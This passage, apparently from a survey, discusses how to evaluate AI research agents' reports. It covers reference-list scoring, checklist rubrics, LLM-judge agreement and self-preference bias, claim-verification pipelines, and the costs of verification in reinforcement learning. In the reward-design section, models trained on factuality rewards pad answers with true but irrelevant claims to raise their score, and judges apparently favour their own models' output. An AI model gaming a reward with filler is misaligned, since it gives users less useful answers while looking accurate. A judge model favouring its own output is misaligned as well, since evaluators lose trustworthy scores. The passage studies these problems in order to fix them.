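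A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the system found 114 eligible studies and the original authors found 64. Two people reviewed every discrepancy. The system also updated the reviews, so some of the 50 extra studies were probably published after the original searches rather than missed by them.

In the new analyses, an effect also became statistically significant in two of the 12 reviews and stopped being significant in one. A small change in an estimate can change its significance, and the system re-extracted the data as well as adding studies, so the added studies may not account for all three changes. But an agent that reported the new result in any of these reviews would contradict the published one.

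*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) repeats a 2021 review of 29 trials. The AI workflow found 22 of them and 17 other eligible trials. The seven it missed were not in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials. Two human reviewers accepted 15 of the 17 extra trials after the workflow had reached no consensus on them. An eligible trial didn't necessarily affect the result, because the review compares several treatments through a network of trials, and a trial could join the network only if its treatments connected it to the others.

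*AutoSynthesis* (2026) gives a smaller example. The system included five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis (a statistical summary of several studies) and added three others. One was a preprint on a site the original authors hadn't searched. Another was about people's preferences for messages written by language models, not how persuasive the messages were, and the meta-analysis's lead author judged it not directly relevant. After these checks, seven of the system's eight studies counted as relevant.

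The next table shows how each re-run would score with the original list of studies as the reference. For the Cochrane reviews, it assumes that the system's 114 studies include all 64 originals.

| Original review | Studies in the original | Studies in the re-run | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Cochrane reviews | 64 | 114 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Review of 29 trials | 29 | 39 | 22 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
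| Meta-analysis of seven studies | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

A reader who saw the precision of 0.56 in the Cochrane row might conclude that nearly half of the system's studies didn't belong, although all 114 were eligible. If the evaluator used the 114 as the reference, the original authors' lists would have a recall of 0.56.

Evaluators do use published reviews in this way. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built from published meta-analyses, counts every unmatched citation as an error. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tool's decisions with the published decisions in Cochrane reviews. At the stage where the tool read full papers, 81.2% of the papers it included were also in the reviews. The study's other figures imply that it counted about 49 of the 377 papers as wrong inclusions, although the Cochrane reviews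 may have been wrong to leave some of them out.

In one study, though, nearly all of the extra papers were mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreements between models and human researchers in six reviews of software engineering. In 59 cases, a model included a paper that the researchers had excluded, and only one of these was due to human error. For example, in a review about women in open-source software, one model included a study of how people manage diabetes because the abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin.

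The models were small and inexpensive and saw only titles and abstracts, so more capable systems should do better. The researchers were also classifying disagreements with their own decisions, which might have made them less likely to find human errors. Even so, the result is a good reason to check unmatched findings before treating them as discoveries. Some disagreements also had no clear right answer. For example, a model excluded a paper about Volvo Trucks from a review of the software industry, but the researcher counted any company that develops software as part of that industry.

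### Questions whose answers change

When the world changes, a reference can become wrong even if its author made no mistake. This happened in OpenAI's test with questions about well-known people, where the stored answers had gone out of date. Evaluators can keep updating the answers or write criteria that don't contain answers.

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) leaves the answers out of its checklists. GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each of the 100 tasks, and experts reviewed it. For a question about the US market for business AI services, one item is "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?" The checklist doesn't give the size, so a new estimate can't make it wrong. Some tasks also contain a placeholder that a program replaces with the date of the evaluation. One of them asks for a report on the evolution of artistic styles from ancient civilizations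 up to that date.

Under this rule, C would no longer lose a point for replacing the old figure, but it wouldn't gain one either. Either figure would satisfy an item on whether the report gives the effect measured in each trial. The judge's instructions require a score of 0 if the requested information is incorrect, but the judge gets only the question, the checklist and the report. It would have to recognize a wrong figure from memory, and it may remember the outdated one.

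Wang, Ming and colleagues check sources separately, using a judge with web access that opens the links in a report and decides whether each page supports the claims that cite it. GPT-5's reports on market-analysis tasks averaged 43.8 citations that failed to support a claim. Yet GPT-5 met 83.4% of the checklist items across the whole benchmark, one of the highest rates. A report can therefore do well on a checklist that contains no answers even if many of its figures lack support. The source check can't establish that a figure is current, since an old page can support an old figure.

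The placeholder helps most with tasks about the present. Other tasks cover fixed periods, such as the market for COVID-19 vaccines between 2021 and 2025. Their answers can also change when researchers revise old estimates, and the checklist again avoids penalizing the revised estimates.

### Whether judges recognize a better conclusion

A better conclusion from the same evidence is harder to identify than a corrected figure, because the judge may not find any single claim to compare. Suppose the reference concludes that the migraine drug works better at a high dose, because the high-dose trial found a larger effect. Report D notes that the two trials measured different outcomes and concludes that nobody can tell which dose works better. D is right, but it fails any criterion that requires the finding that the high dose works better.

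Jiang and colleagues leave little room for such objections. If a filing gives figures without evaluating them, the reference answer must not evaluate them either. The judges also have an error category for speculative conclusions that the facts don't justify. This category helps them catch careless reasoning, but they still have to distinguish sound new inferences from speculative ones, and the reference answer gives them no example of a sound new inference.

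*LiveResearchBench* scores the depth of analysis directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 compare each report with one from a baseline agent. They rate both on how detailed the reasoning is, whether it considers implications and trade-offs, how critically it treats assumptions, how it uses evidence, and how much of the text is substantive. D's objection could raise its rating for critical treatment of assumptions, whatever the other report concluded.

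Wang, Ming and colleagues found fairly high agreement with human judgment. In 40 comparisons where three candidate judges all made the same choice, a human expert agreed with them 95% of the time. In 40 where the judges disagreed, the expert preferred the decision of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 in 92.5% of cases. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert had already seen the judges' reasoning and a preference for either model counted as a success.

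The agreement is also about depth, not correctness, because the judges are instructed to ignore factual errors. If D had wrongly objected that the trials measured different outcomes, the objection could have earned just as much. Both reports in each comparison came from AI agents, so the test doesn't show whether a judge can tell when an agent has reasoned better than an expert.

Judges may also be biased on that question. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which language-model judges favored their own output or that of closely related models.

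If a model judges its own report against an expert's, it may therefore prefer its own conclusion even when the expert's is better. The same bias would help D, whose conclusion is an improvement, but we couldn't tell from the score which case had occurred. A judge from another developer might be less biased, unless it also prefers writing that resembles its own. A similar bias could have affected the depth scores in *LiveResearchBench*, where GPT-5 was both one of the judges and the model behind the baseline agent. The only two systems that clearly beat the baseline ran on GPT-5 and Gemini, the same model families as the judges. Bias can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary web search did not beat the baseline.

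## Checking whether an addition is true

To tell report B's true additions from invented ones, an evaluator needs a verifier that looks for evidence outside the reference.

One of B's additions is the third trial of the migraine drug. Suppose B links to the trial's paper and writes, "In a later trial, it caused dizziness in 9% of patients at the higher dose, against 4% on placebo, which should worry anyone who drives for a living."

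The evaluator could ask whether the linked paper supports the claim, whether any good source supports it, or whether the claim is true. The answers can differ. If the agent linked to the wrong page, another source may still support the claim. If the linked paper reports 9% because of a mistake in its data, it supports a false claim. A claim can also be true before anyone has published evidence for it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that evaluators usually check only the cited source, which may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

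### From a sentence to a verdict

A verifier usually starts by splitting the sentence into claims it can check separately. Here it might get three: the drug caused dizziness in 9% of patients at the higher dose, 4% of patients on placebo had dizziness, and drivers should worry. Splitting has no natural stopping point, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) show in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They start with a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York, divide it by state, and eventually reach "California exists".

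How finely the verifier splits the report into claims affects the score, because verified precision is a share of claims. If three of B's 20 claims are wrong, its verified precision is 17/20, or 0.85. If the verifier splits each of the five additions into three true claims, the score rises to 27/30, or 0.90, although the report hasn't changed.

Splitting can also lose claims. When Han and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to extract claims from reports, it recovered about 91% of those human annotators had identified. An addition among the other 9% would never reach the verifier.

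Next, the verifier restores the context each claim needs by replacing "it" with the drug's name, identifying the trial and stating the higher dose in milligrams. If the verifier leaves out the dose, it may find a page that reports dizziness in 5% of patients at the lower dose and reject a true claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric cars in which a guest supports government regulations. A verifier that checks only whether the guest "supports government regulations" might find that the same person opposes healthcare regulation and wrongly mark the claim false.

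To test for this problem, they propose having a model write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. The verifier then searches for evidence on each version separately. If the verdicts differ, the first version lacked something important. The verdicts can match even when the verifier has made a mistake. For example, a verifier might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence describing a political adviser named Miller as the architect of an immigration policy, then confirm it with a page about someone who designs buildings.

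*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a model to write better claims by scoring each one on a checklist. The largest weight, 0.40, goes to whether a reader could find the right evidence from the claim alone. Using explicit names gets 0.30, while including necessary qualifiers, such as time and place, and adding nothing unsupported get 0.15 each. The last criterion matters because a model can insert a wrong detail, such as an incorrect dose, when it restores context to a claim.

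The verifier then drops what it can't check, such as the advice to drivers. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, rewrites a sentence to keep only its checkable part. If a sentence has two possible meanings and the context doesn't show which one the writer intended, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. This prevents the verifier from judging a claim the report never made, but a true finding in an ambiguous sentence gets no credit.

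A better analysis is especially easy to discard by mistake at this step. Huang and colleagues exclude opinions, hypotheses, forecasts and speculation. Report D's statement that the two migraine trials measured different outcomes is clearly checkable. Its conclusion that nobody can tell which dose works better follows from the facts, but could look like an opinion. Models also make mistakes when separating checkable claims from the rest. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 79% on this task in tests by Han and colleagues.

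The verifier searches for evidence on the remaining claims. It may miss a drug trial because the paper uses the drug's chemical name and the query uses the brand name, or it may find the paper but lack access to the full text. Neither failure is evidence against the claim, but a verifier that has to answer "supported" or "unsupported" will often choose "unsupported".

It may also stop searching too early. *OpenFC* (2026), which trains a fact-checker with reinforcement learning, notes that rewarding only the verdict gives equal credit to two attempts that reach the same answer, however much evidence each gathered. Its reward therefore gives up to 1 for the outcome and up to 0.15 more for good use of search tools. It treats three searches or page visits as deep enough and gradually reduces the extra reward for redundant ones.

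After the search, the verifier has to read what it found. Search engines return only a short excerpt from each page. For the third trial, this might be a line from the abstract that describes the drug as "generally well tolerated", while the dizziness figures appear only in a table near the end of the paper. Han and colleagues' verifier was more accurate but more expensive when it read whole pages. Its F1 against expert labels was 91.6%, at $3.46 per thousand claims, compared with 87.3% and $0.95 when it read only the passages that seemed relevant.

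Finally, the verifier compares the evidence with the claim. The main danger is ignoring a qualifier. For example, SciFact, a dataset of labeled scientific claims, lists as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract used as evidence for this label reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported that carriers of one rare variant had 2.26 times the odds of breast cancer (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 5.15). Huang and colleagues reviewed the label and changed it to false because the evidence didn't justify a claim about the whole gene.

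By their own definition, a sentence is "supported" only if at least one source supports every factual part of it, directly or by valid inference, and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. If some part remains unsettled, the sentence is "inconclusive", and if a reliable source refutes a part without equally strong support on the other side, it is "contradictory". So if B gave the wrong placebo figure, its correct figure for the drug would get no credit, because both are in the same sentence.

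### Checking the cited page

FACT, the citation check that Du and colleagues use alongside RACE, compares statements with the pages they cite and involves no open search. A language model lists each statement in the report with the web address cited for it. If several statements with the same address express the same fact, the model keeps only one, so an agent can't raise its score by repeating itself. A program then downloads the text of each page, and a judge decides whether the text supports the statement.

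This gives each agent two scores. Citation accuracy is how often the cited page supports the statement, and effective citations are the average number of supported statements per report. Google's agent had an accuracy of 81.4% and 111 effective citations. OpenAI's had 78.0% and 41, and Perplexity's had 90.2% and 31.

Unlike recall, the number of effective citations rises with each supported addition. But FACT checks only whether the cited page supports the claim. It would count the 9% figure as supported even if the investigators had since corrected it, and as unsupported if the program could download only the abstract. It wouldn't check the figure at all if B had no link after the sentence.

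Even a check of the cited page can give different failures the same score. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests 14 models on 130 research questions and scores a citation 1 if the source supports the facts and 0 if it contradicts them, doesn't contain them or leaves the judge uncertain. An evaluator who wants to know whether an addition is false needs to separate the cases scored 0, because a page that contradicts the dizziness figure is much stronger evidence against it than a page that doesn't mention dizziness.

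*ReportBench* gives an example of a partly correct statement by OpenAI's agent. The agent described a way of training models to write database queries and cited a paper that does contain the method, but attributed it to "Kulkarni et al.", although nobody of that name is among the paper's authors. *ReportBench* counts this as a hallucination. That is reasonable when checking the statement as a whole, but a reader who wanted to know how the method worked would still have learned something true. An evaluator could split the statement into a claim about the method and a claim about its authors, then credit the first and reject the second.

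### Claims without a citation

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence. B's next sentence might be "The dizziness usually passed within a day", with no link, because the reader can see that it concerns the same trial.

Han and colleagues handle such sentences by tracing them back to earlier citations. They sort claims into six types. Type A has its own citation, while types B and C depend on a citation elsewhere in the same paragraph or in an earlier one. Types D to F cover statements about the report's structure, its own internal content, and claims with no source that the verifier can recover. For a sentence $s_i$, a language model finds the set $R(s_i)$ of earlier sentences on which its meaning depends. The verifier then collects the candidate sources

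$$V(s_i)=C(s_i)\cup\bigcup_{k\in R(s_i)}C(s_k)$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of sources that sentence $s$ cites directly. The sentence about how long the dizziness lasted has no sources of its own, so it inherits the link to the trial's paper. An inherited source counts only if it actually supports the claim. If the model traces the sentence to the wrong paper, the usual result is that a true claim fails.

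This checks more claims, but still only against sources that the report cites. One of their examples is a report's unsourced claim that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The verifier puts it in type F and doesn't look for evidence elsewhere. If B had mentioned the third trial without a citation, the verifier would have left that addition unchecked too.

Han and colleagues also compared their judges' scores with those of human experts, two of whom rated each of 45 reports. The average correlation was 0.73 between the judges and the experts, and 0.81 between the experts. When ranking pairs of reports, the judges agreed with the experts 84% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time. These figures are for the rubric scores for overall quality, which the judges assign without checking sources. The evidence on claim checking is the F1 of 87.3% achieved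 by the version that reads only relevant passages.

*ReportBench* also uses web searches to check uncited claims. A language model extracts the factual statements that have no citation and removes common knowledge. Two Google models with web access then check each remaining statement three times, and the majority of the six verdicts decides. The share of votes measures confidence. However, the two models are closely related, and repeated answers from one model tend to contain the same mistakes, so the six verdicts are weaker evidence than six independent verdicts would be.

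OpenAI's agent made about 88 cited statements per report, of which 78.9% matched their source, and 39 uncited ones, of which 95.8% passed the web check. These rates don't show that agents are more reliable when they don't cite anything, because the two checks were different. A cited statement had to agree with one particular page, while an uncited one could pass if the models found support anywhere. The uncited statements may also have been easier to get right, since writers tend to cite the more specific ones.

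Google's agent scored lower than OpenAI's, with 72.9% of its cited statements matching their source, but FACT ranked Google's higher. The two benchmarks use different tasks and judges, so small differences in citation accuracy may not show which agent is more careful.

### Searching beyond the report's own sources

Verifiers that search independently grew out of methods for checking shorter texts. FActScore (2023) split biographies into small facts and checked each against Wikipedia. This worked well when Wikipedia had a detailed article, but a true fact missing from the article counted as unsupported, much as a true addition fails to match a reference report. SAFE (2024) built on FActScore's method of splitting text but searched Google for evidence, so other web pages could confirm facts missing from Wikipedia. VeriScore (2024) also searched the web but first dropped unverifiable claims.

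These methods suit simple facts, such as where someone was born. Huang and colleagues tested whether the methods also work on research reports. Their test set has 621 claims from 15 reports in five fields, including public health and control theory. Experts revised the labels over several rounds. The researchers merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported" and asked each verifier for a verdict on every claim.

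In the next table, recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepted, and precision is the share of accepted claims that were supported. The costs are estimates based on December 2025 token prices. Huang and colleagues treat the cost of the first four methods as negligible and don't estimate the cost of running DeepFact-Eval on other models.

| Verifier | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per claim |
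|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 48.9% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 53.0% | negligible |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 63.2% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, deeper search | GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 66.1% | 99.2% | 79.3% | $0.28 |
| SmolAgents | GPT-4.1 | 68.8% | 58.0% | 86.7% | 69.5% | $0.62 |
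| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 79.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 82.2% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 5 | GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% | 83.1% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 86.9% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | Qwen3-32B | 72.5% | 78.1% | 76.6% | 77.4% | – |
| DeepFact-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 85.0% | – |
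| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 89.9% | – |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a verifier that accepted everything would have been right about 60% of the time. All four of the cheap methods did worse than that. (The figures for SmolAgents don't fit together. With its precision and recall, accuracy on this set should be nearer 55%, so at least one of the three is probably wrong.)

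Methods that use little compute mostly fail by rejecting true claims. They split each sentence into small facts and look for each one in search snippets. But a single passage rarely states a research report's finding in full, because the evidence is often spread across a paper's methods, tables and discussion. When the snippets contain no match, they tend to label the finding "unsupported".

Splitting a sentence into parts makes this worse, because the sentence fails if any part fails. Huang and colleagues applied this rule to make the methods comparable. If a true sentence has four parts and the verifier has an independent 80% chance of confirming each, it accepts the sentence only 41% of the time. An evaluator who credited each part separately would reject fewer true findings.

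GPT-Researcher has the opposite weakness. Huang and colleagues adapted this agent, which writes research reports, to check claims. It accepted nearly every supported claim, but also about three-quarters of the unsupported ones, judging from its precision and the share of supported claims in the set. The researchers attribute this to the agent accepting pages that cover the right topic but don't support the specific claim. For the migraine drug, it might accept a page about side effects in general. Searching more deeply raised the cost by more than half and slightly lowered accuracy.

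DeepFact-Eval, their own verifier, first reads the whole report for context on the claim. It writes up to five search queries, and a cheaper model summarizes the documents found. It then queries each document with specific questions to recover details that the summary omitted. For B's addition, one question might be how many patients at the higher dose reported dizziness. If the evidence is insufficient, it can search once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

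If the error rates in this test carried over to additions, VeriScore would accept about two of B's five true additions and about one of five invented ones. GPT-Researcher would accept all five true ones and about four invented ones. DeepFact-Eval would accept four or five true ones and about one invented one.

Even DeepFact-Eval's verdict would be weak evidence if most additions were false. If only 20 of 100 additions were true, it would accept about 18 of the true ones and about 18 of the 80 false ones, so an accepted addition would be as likely to be false as true. This calculation is rough, partly because Huang and colleagues created about half of the unsupported claims by inserting errors into real sentences, and an agent's own mistakes could be easier or harder to detect.

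The comparison may also favor DeepFact-Eval, because experts had considered its verdicts when they revised the labels. Its results on other datasets are a partial check. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench. After reviewing the disagreements, Huang and colleagues estimated its real accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%, though they judged many of the disagreements themselves. On ExpertQA, it disagreed with 45% of the labels in a sample of 200. When experts reviewed 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

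A wider search can find evidence that a check of the cited page would miss. For example, the SciFact dataset labels as true the claim that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind the label supports the claim, but DeepFact-Eval rejected it because newer research with longer follow-up had found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer research doesn't fully settle the question, since it covers a broader set of conditions, including high blood pressure, while the claim is only about serious events.

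### The cost of checking every addition

A benchmark may need to check each report only once, but training produces several reports for every question and repeats this many times. Consider one question with eight rollouts, each of which contains 30 additions. The verifier has 240 claims to check:

| Verifier, with GPT-4.1 | Cost per claim | Cost for 240 claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | $1.16 | $278.40 |
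| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 5 | $0.30 | $72.00 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | $0.21 | $50.40 |
| GPT-Researcher | $0.18 | $43.20 |

A training step with 128 questions would cost about $35,600 with the full version of DeepFact-Eval and $6,450 with groups of ten. Cheaper models would reduce this, but checking one claim by reading dozens of documents will still cost much more than matching it against a list.

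Grouping works because related claims often need the same documents. It leaves recall almost the same but lowers precision from 85.7% to 76.4%, so nearly all the extra errors are false claims that the verifier accepts. The share of unsupported claims it accepts rises from a little under a quarter to about two-fifths. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but grouping may not be worth it in training, because the policy would have more opportunities to earn rewards for false additions.

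Checking only the cited pages is far cheaper. Han and colleagues report a cost of $0.95 per thousand claims, so checking 240 claims would cost about 23 cents. An evaluator could run this check first and do the wider search only for additions that pass, but then a true addition with a bad citation would never get the wider search.

Another way to save money is to check only the claims that could change a judge's decision. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which grades reports both individually and in pairs, lets its judge request verification of such claims. The verifier looks at the cited page first and searches further only if necessary. For 360 reports, the verifier used about 108 million recorded tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for), or about 300,000 per report. DeepFact-Eval uses more than 500,000 tokens for a single claim.

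With or without verification, the system agreed with a human reviewer's preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. This is weak evidence about whether the verifier caught false claims, because the reviewer, like the experts in the test of RACE, may not have checked many facts.

Evaluators can also save each verdict and reuse it, since several rollouts on one question will often find the same trial. If the 240 additions included only 100 different claims, the full version of DeepFact-Eval would cost $116 instead of $278.40. The evaluator would need to recognize reliably when two differently worded sentences make the same claim, and a wrong verdict would affect every rollout that reused it.

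Time is also a constraint. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that computing rewards with FActScore, one of the simpler methods, took 1,056 seconds per training step. Its proposed alternative took 127 seconds. That method prepares checklists and trains reward models in advance and doesn't search during training, so it can't look up a trial that neither covers. This brings back the problem that verification is meant to solve.

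### Results that no source reports

Huang and colleagues compare their verifiers to expert literature reviewers rather than laboratory scientists. Such a verifier can confirm that someone has reported a result but can't run a new trial to check whether it is right.

A wider search is of limited help with B's third trial, because the paper B cites may be the only source for the dizziness figures. The search could find a correction, a retraction, a critical comment, or a public registry entry for the trial to check the paper against. If it finds none of these, the verdict still depends on one paper.

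Some verifiers accept a claim once they find a source that supports it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a verifier decides whether the central claim of a web document is real or misleading. Its instructions warn that fabricated documents often have plausible addresses that lead nowhere, and require a web search before it rejects anything. They also tell it to prefer "real" once it finds a real source that materially supports the claim. This protects true claims that the model has never encountered, but it treats support from one source as proof that a claim is true.

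A result that no source reports is harder still to check. Suppose B's agent had combined the patient data from all three trials and found that the drug doesn't work in people over 65. Nobody has published this, so a search would find neither support nor contradiction. Huang and colleagues would define this claim as "inconclusive", and in their comparison of verifiers it would count as "unsupported", the same verdict an invented trial would get.

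The evaluator can check some additions by repeating the work instead of searching for a source. The simplest of these are calculations from published figures. If dizziness affected 9% of patients on the drug and 4% on placebo, then there was one extra case for every 20 patients treated, because 1/(0.09 − 0.04) = 20. A literature search might not find this figure, but a program can confirm it immediately, provided that the 9% and 4% are right. The same applies to growth rates, currency conversions, totals and many statistical tests.

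To check a result that comes from data, such as the finding about people over 65, the evaluator would need the patient data and the agent's program to run the analysis again. *ScientistOne* (2026) includes a simpler check for papers that an AI system writes about its own experiments. The system labels each claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment's log. A program then compares each numerical claim with the log, allowing for rounding and for differences in format, such as percentages and fractions. The system automatically drops claims labeled "unsourced". The check can show that the paper reports the experiment accurately, but a badly designed experiment would still pass if the numbers matched.

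When a field has exact rules, a program can check individual steps of an argument. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) has a model write its reasoning in a fixed format. A program then extracts the claims and checks them by comparing numbers, looking up rules or running a solver, without using a language model as judge. An ordinary research report has no such format, so someone would first have to translate its claims. Also, few claims in medicine or history follow from exact rules.

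The strongest check for a mathematical addition is a formal proof, where one can be written. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to reward a model that solves mathematics problems. The model answers each question several times, and the Lean verifier tests only the most common answer. This adds about 200 seconds to each training step of 128 questions, or 1.6 seconds per question, and less as the system reuses saved results. Once a proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, whether or not any paper or reference report contains it. The evaluator still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the report.

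## How much to pay for a verified addition

Even a perfect verifier wouldn't settle how much an addition is worth, because a report can contain any number of true statements that nobody needs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model trained to give accurate answers. Its answer to a question about who Leon Wildes was identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed, but most of it had nothing to do with Wildes.

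The reward they eventually chose has three parts:

$$r=\frac{S}{C+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu Q$$

Here $C$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that VeriScore finds supported. $Q$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 if not. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ determine how much detail and relevance count. Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model with different combinations of these parts, then had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the untrained model:

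| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers more accurate but less useful, and rewarding detail as well made them more accurate still and even less useful. Padding can raise precision because general facts about immigration law, for example, are easier to get right than facts about one attorney. Adding a relevance term reversed the loss of usefulness, but increasing the weight on detail tenfold made the answers less useful again.

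Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated this training with a tenth of the steps and did not reproduce the gains in precision and detail. The trained models that gave long answers included filler, meaning true claims that don't address the question, in 36% to 46% of their biographies. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward was at the low end of this range, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward caused more filler. But the reward did rise with the number of filler claims, which creates an incentive to add them.

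### Deciding which true claims qualify

A judge can assess relevance for the whole answer, as $Q$ does, or claim by claim. Suppose someone adds five true trivialities to report A, in which 12 of 15 claims are supported. With $\lambda=0.01$, this raises the reward by about 0.06. If the padding makes the judge prefer the untrained model's answer, the report loses 0.10 (with $\mu=0.1$), which outweighs the gain. But padding still raises the reward when it doesn't change the result of the comparison, either because the answer would have lost anyway or because it is good enough to win despite the padding.

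A filter on individual claims avoids this, but it can also remove relevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more varied questions. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the model's decision was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

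A filter this strict could discard many good additions, since the relevance of an unexpected finding may be the hardest to see. The error rates suggest that, with fairly little extra work, the evaluator can fix this by trusting the filter when it keeps a claim and asking a second judge to review only the claims it removes.

The evaluator also has to avoid crediting the same finding twice. VeriScore credits repeated claims, and a verifier that splits B's sentence about dizziness into three parts might credit each part. In *TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents get scientific data and an open-ended goal and report what they discover. To avoid double counting, the judge groups discoveries in the same report that share an object, scope, type of relation, direction and key evidence. This reduced 724 reported discoveries to 630. The judge never groups discoveries across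 reports, so an agent loses no credit when another agent reports the same discovery.

Finally, the addition has to be new relative to the reference. If a report states a reference point twice in different words, the matcher might recognize one version and miss the other. The verifier would then confirm the missed version, and the report would get credit twice for the same point. To prevent this, the judge could check each verified addition against the reference again to see whether the reference already implies it.

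### New compared with what?

Some developers score novelty explicitly, but not necessarily relative to a reference report. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes a small research agent whose training includes rewards for individual paragraphs. A judge rates each paragraph from 1 to 5 on relevance, coverage, depth and novelty. The novelty rating depends on whether the paragraph covers aspects that relate to what the user wanted but don't follow directly from the request. A paragraph gets the lowest rating if it strictly follows the request without further insight, and the highest if it covers many new and highly relevant aspects.

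By this standard, a paragraph on side effects could be novel if the user asked only how well the migraine drug works, even if the reference has a whole section on side effects. A novel paragraph can still be false, so the reward includes separate checks on its claims and citations. One check uses F1 to compare the citations with a reference list, so Report B's third trial might raise the novelty rating while its citation lowers the F1 score. In the final stage of training, the developers drop the reference list and grade the whole report on the same four dimensions as RACE.

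*TruthInsightBench* compares discoveries with the scientific literature and gives up to 10 of 100 points for novelty. Four of those points are for forming the claim from the supplied data instead of taking it from outside material. The other six are for contributing an object, relation, result or boundary that is not in the literature published before a fixed date. That date is before the publication of the study that supplied the data, so an agent that rediscovers the study's findings can still get credit for novelty.

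The third migraine trial would earn few or none of these points, because another team ran it and published the result. It would still be a valuable addition for a reader of the report. A combined analysis of all three trials that nobody had published could earn all ten points if the agent had the patient data.

Neither definition quite works for crediting findings that a reference report lacks. *AgentCPM-Report* can reward material already in the reference, while *TruthInsightBench* can give no credit for a published finding that the reference missed. An evaluator who wants to credit report B has to check whether its findings are missing from the reference and treat originality as a separate question.

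### Importance and length

A claim can be true, relevant and new but still not matter much. The months in which the third trial recruited its patients are relevant, but removing them wouldn't change what a reader should conclude about the drug, whereas removing the dizziness figures might.

Evaluators dealt with this problem long before deep research agents existed. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot for one of the tests in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The pilot had 25 questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" For each question, assessors listed facts about the subject and marked as vital those that a good definition had to include.

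Recall was easy to calculate from these lists, but precision wasn't, because assessors found it impractical to count every fact in an answer. Voorhees asks, for example, how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", a fragment about the actor Christopher Reeve. Scoring recall alone would have rewarded systems for copying everything, a problem that *DRBench* later solved with a cutoff.

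The solution was to charge for length. Each listed fact in an answer, vital or not, gave it an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. If $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $a$ its total allowance, then

$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{a}{\ell}\right),\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

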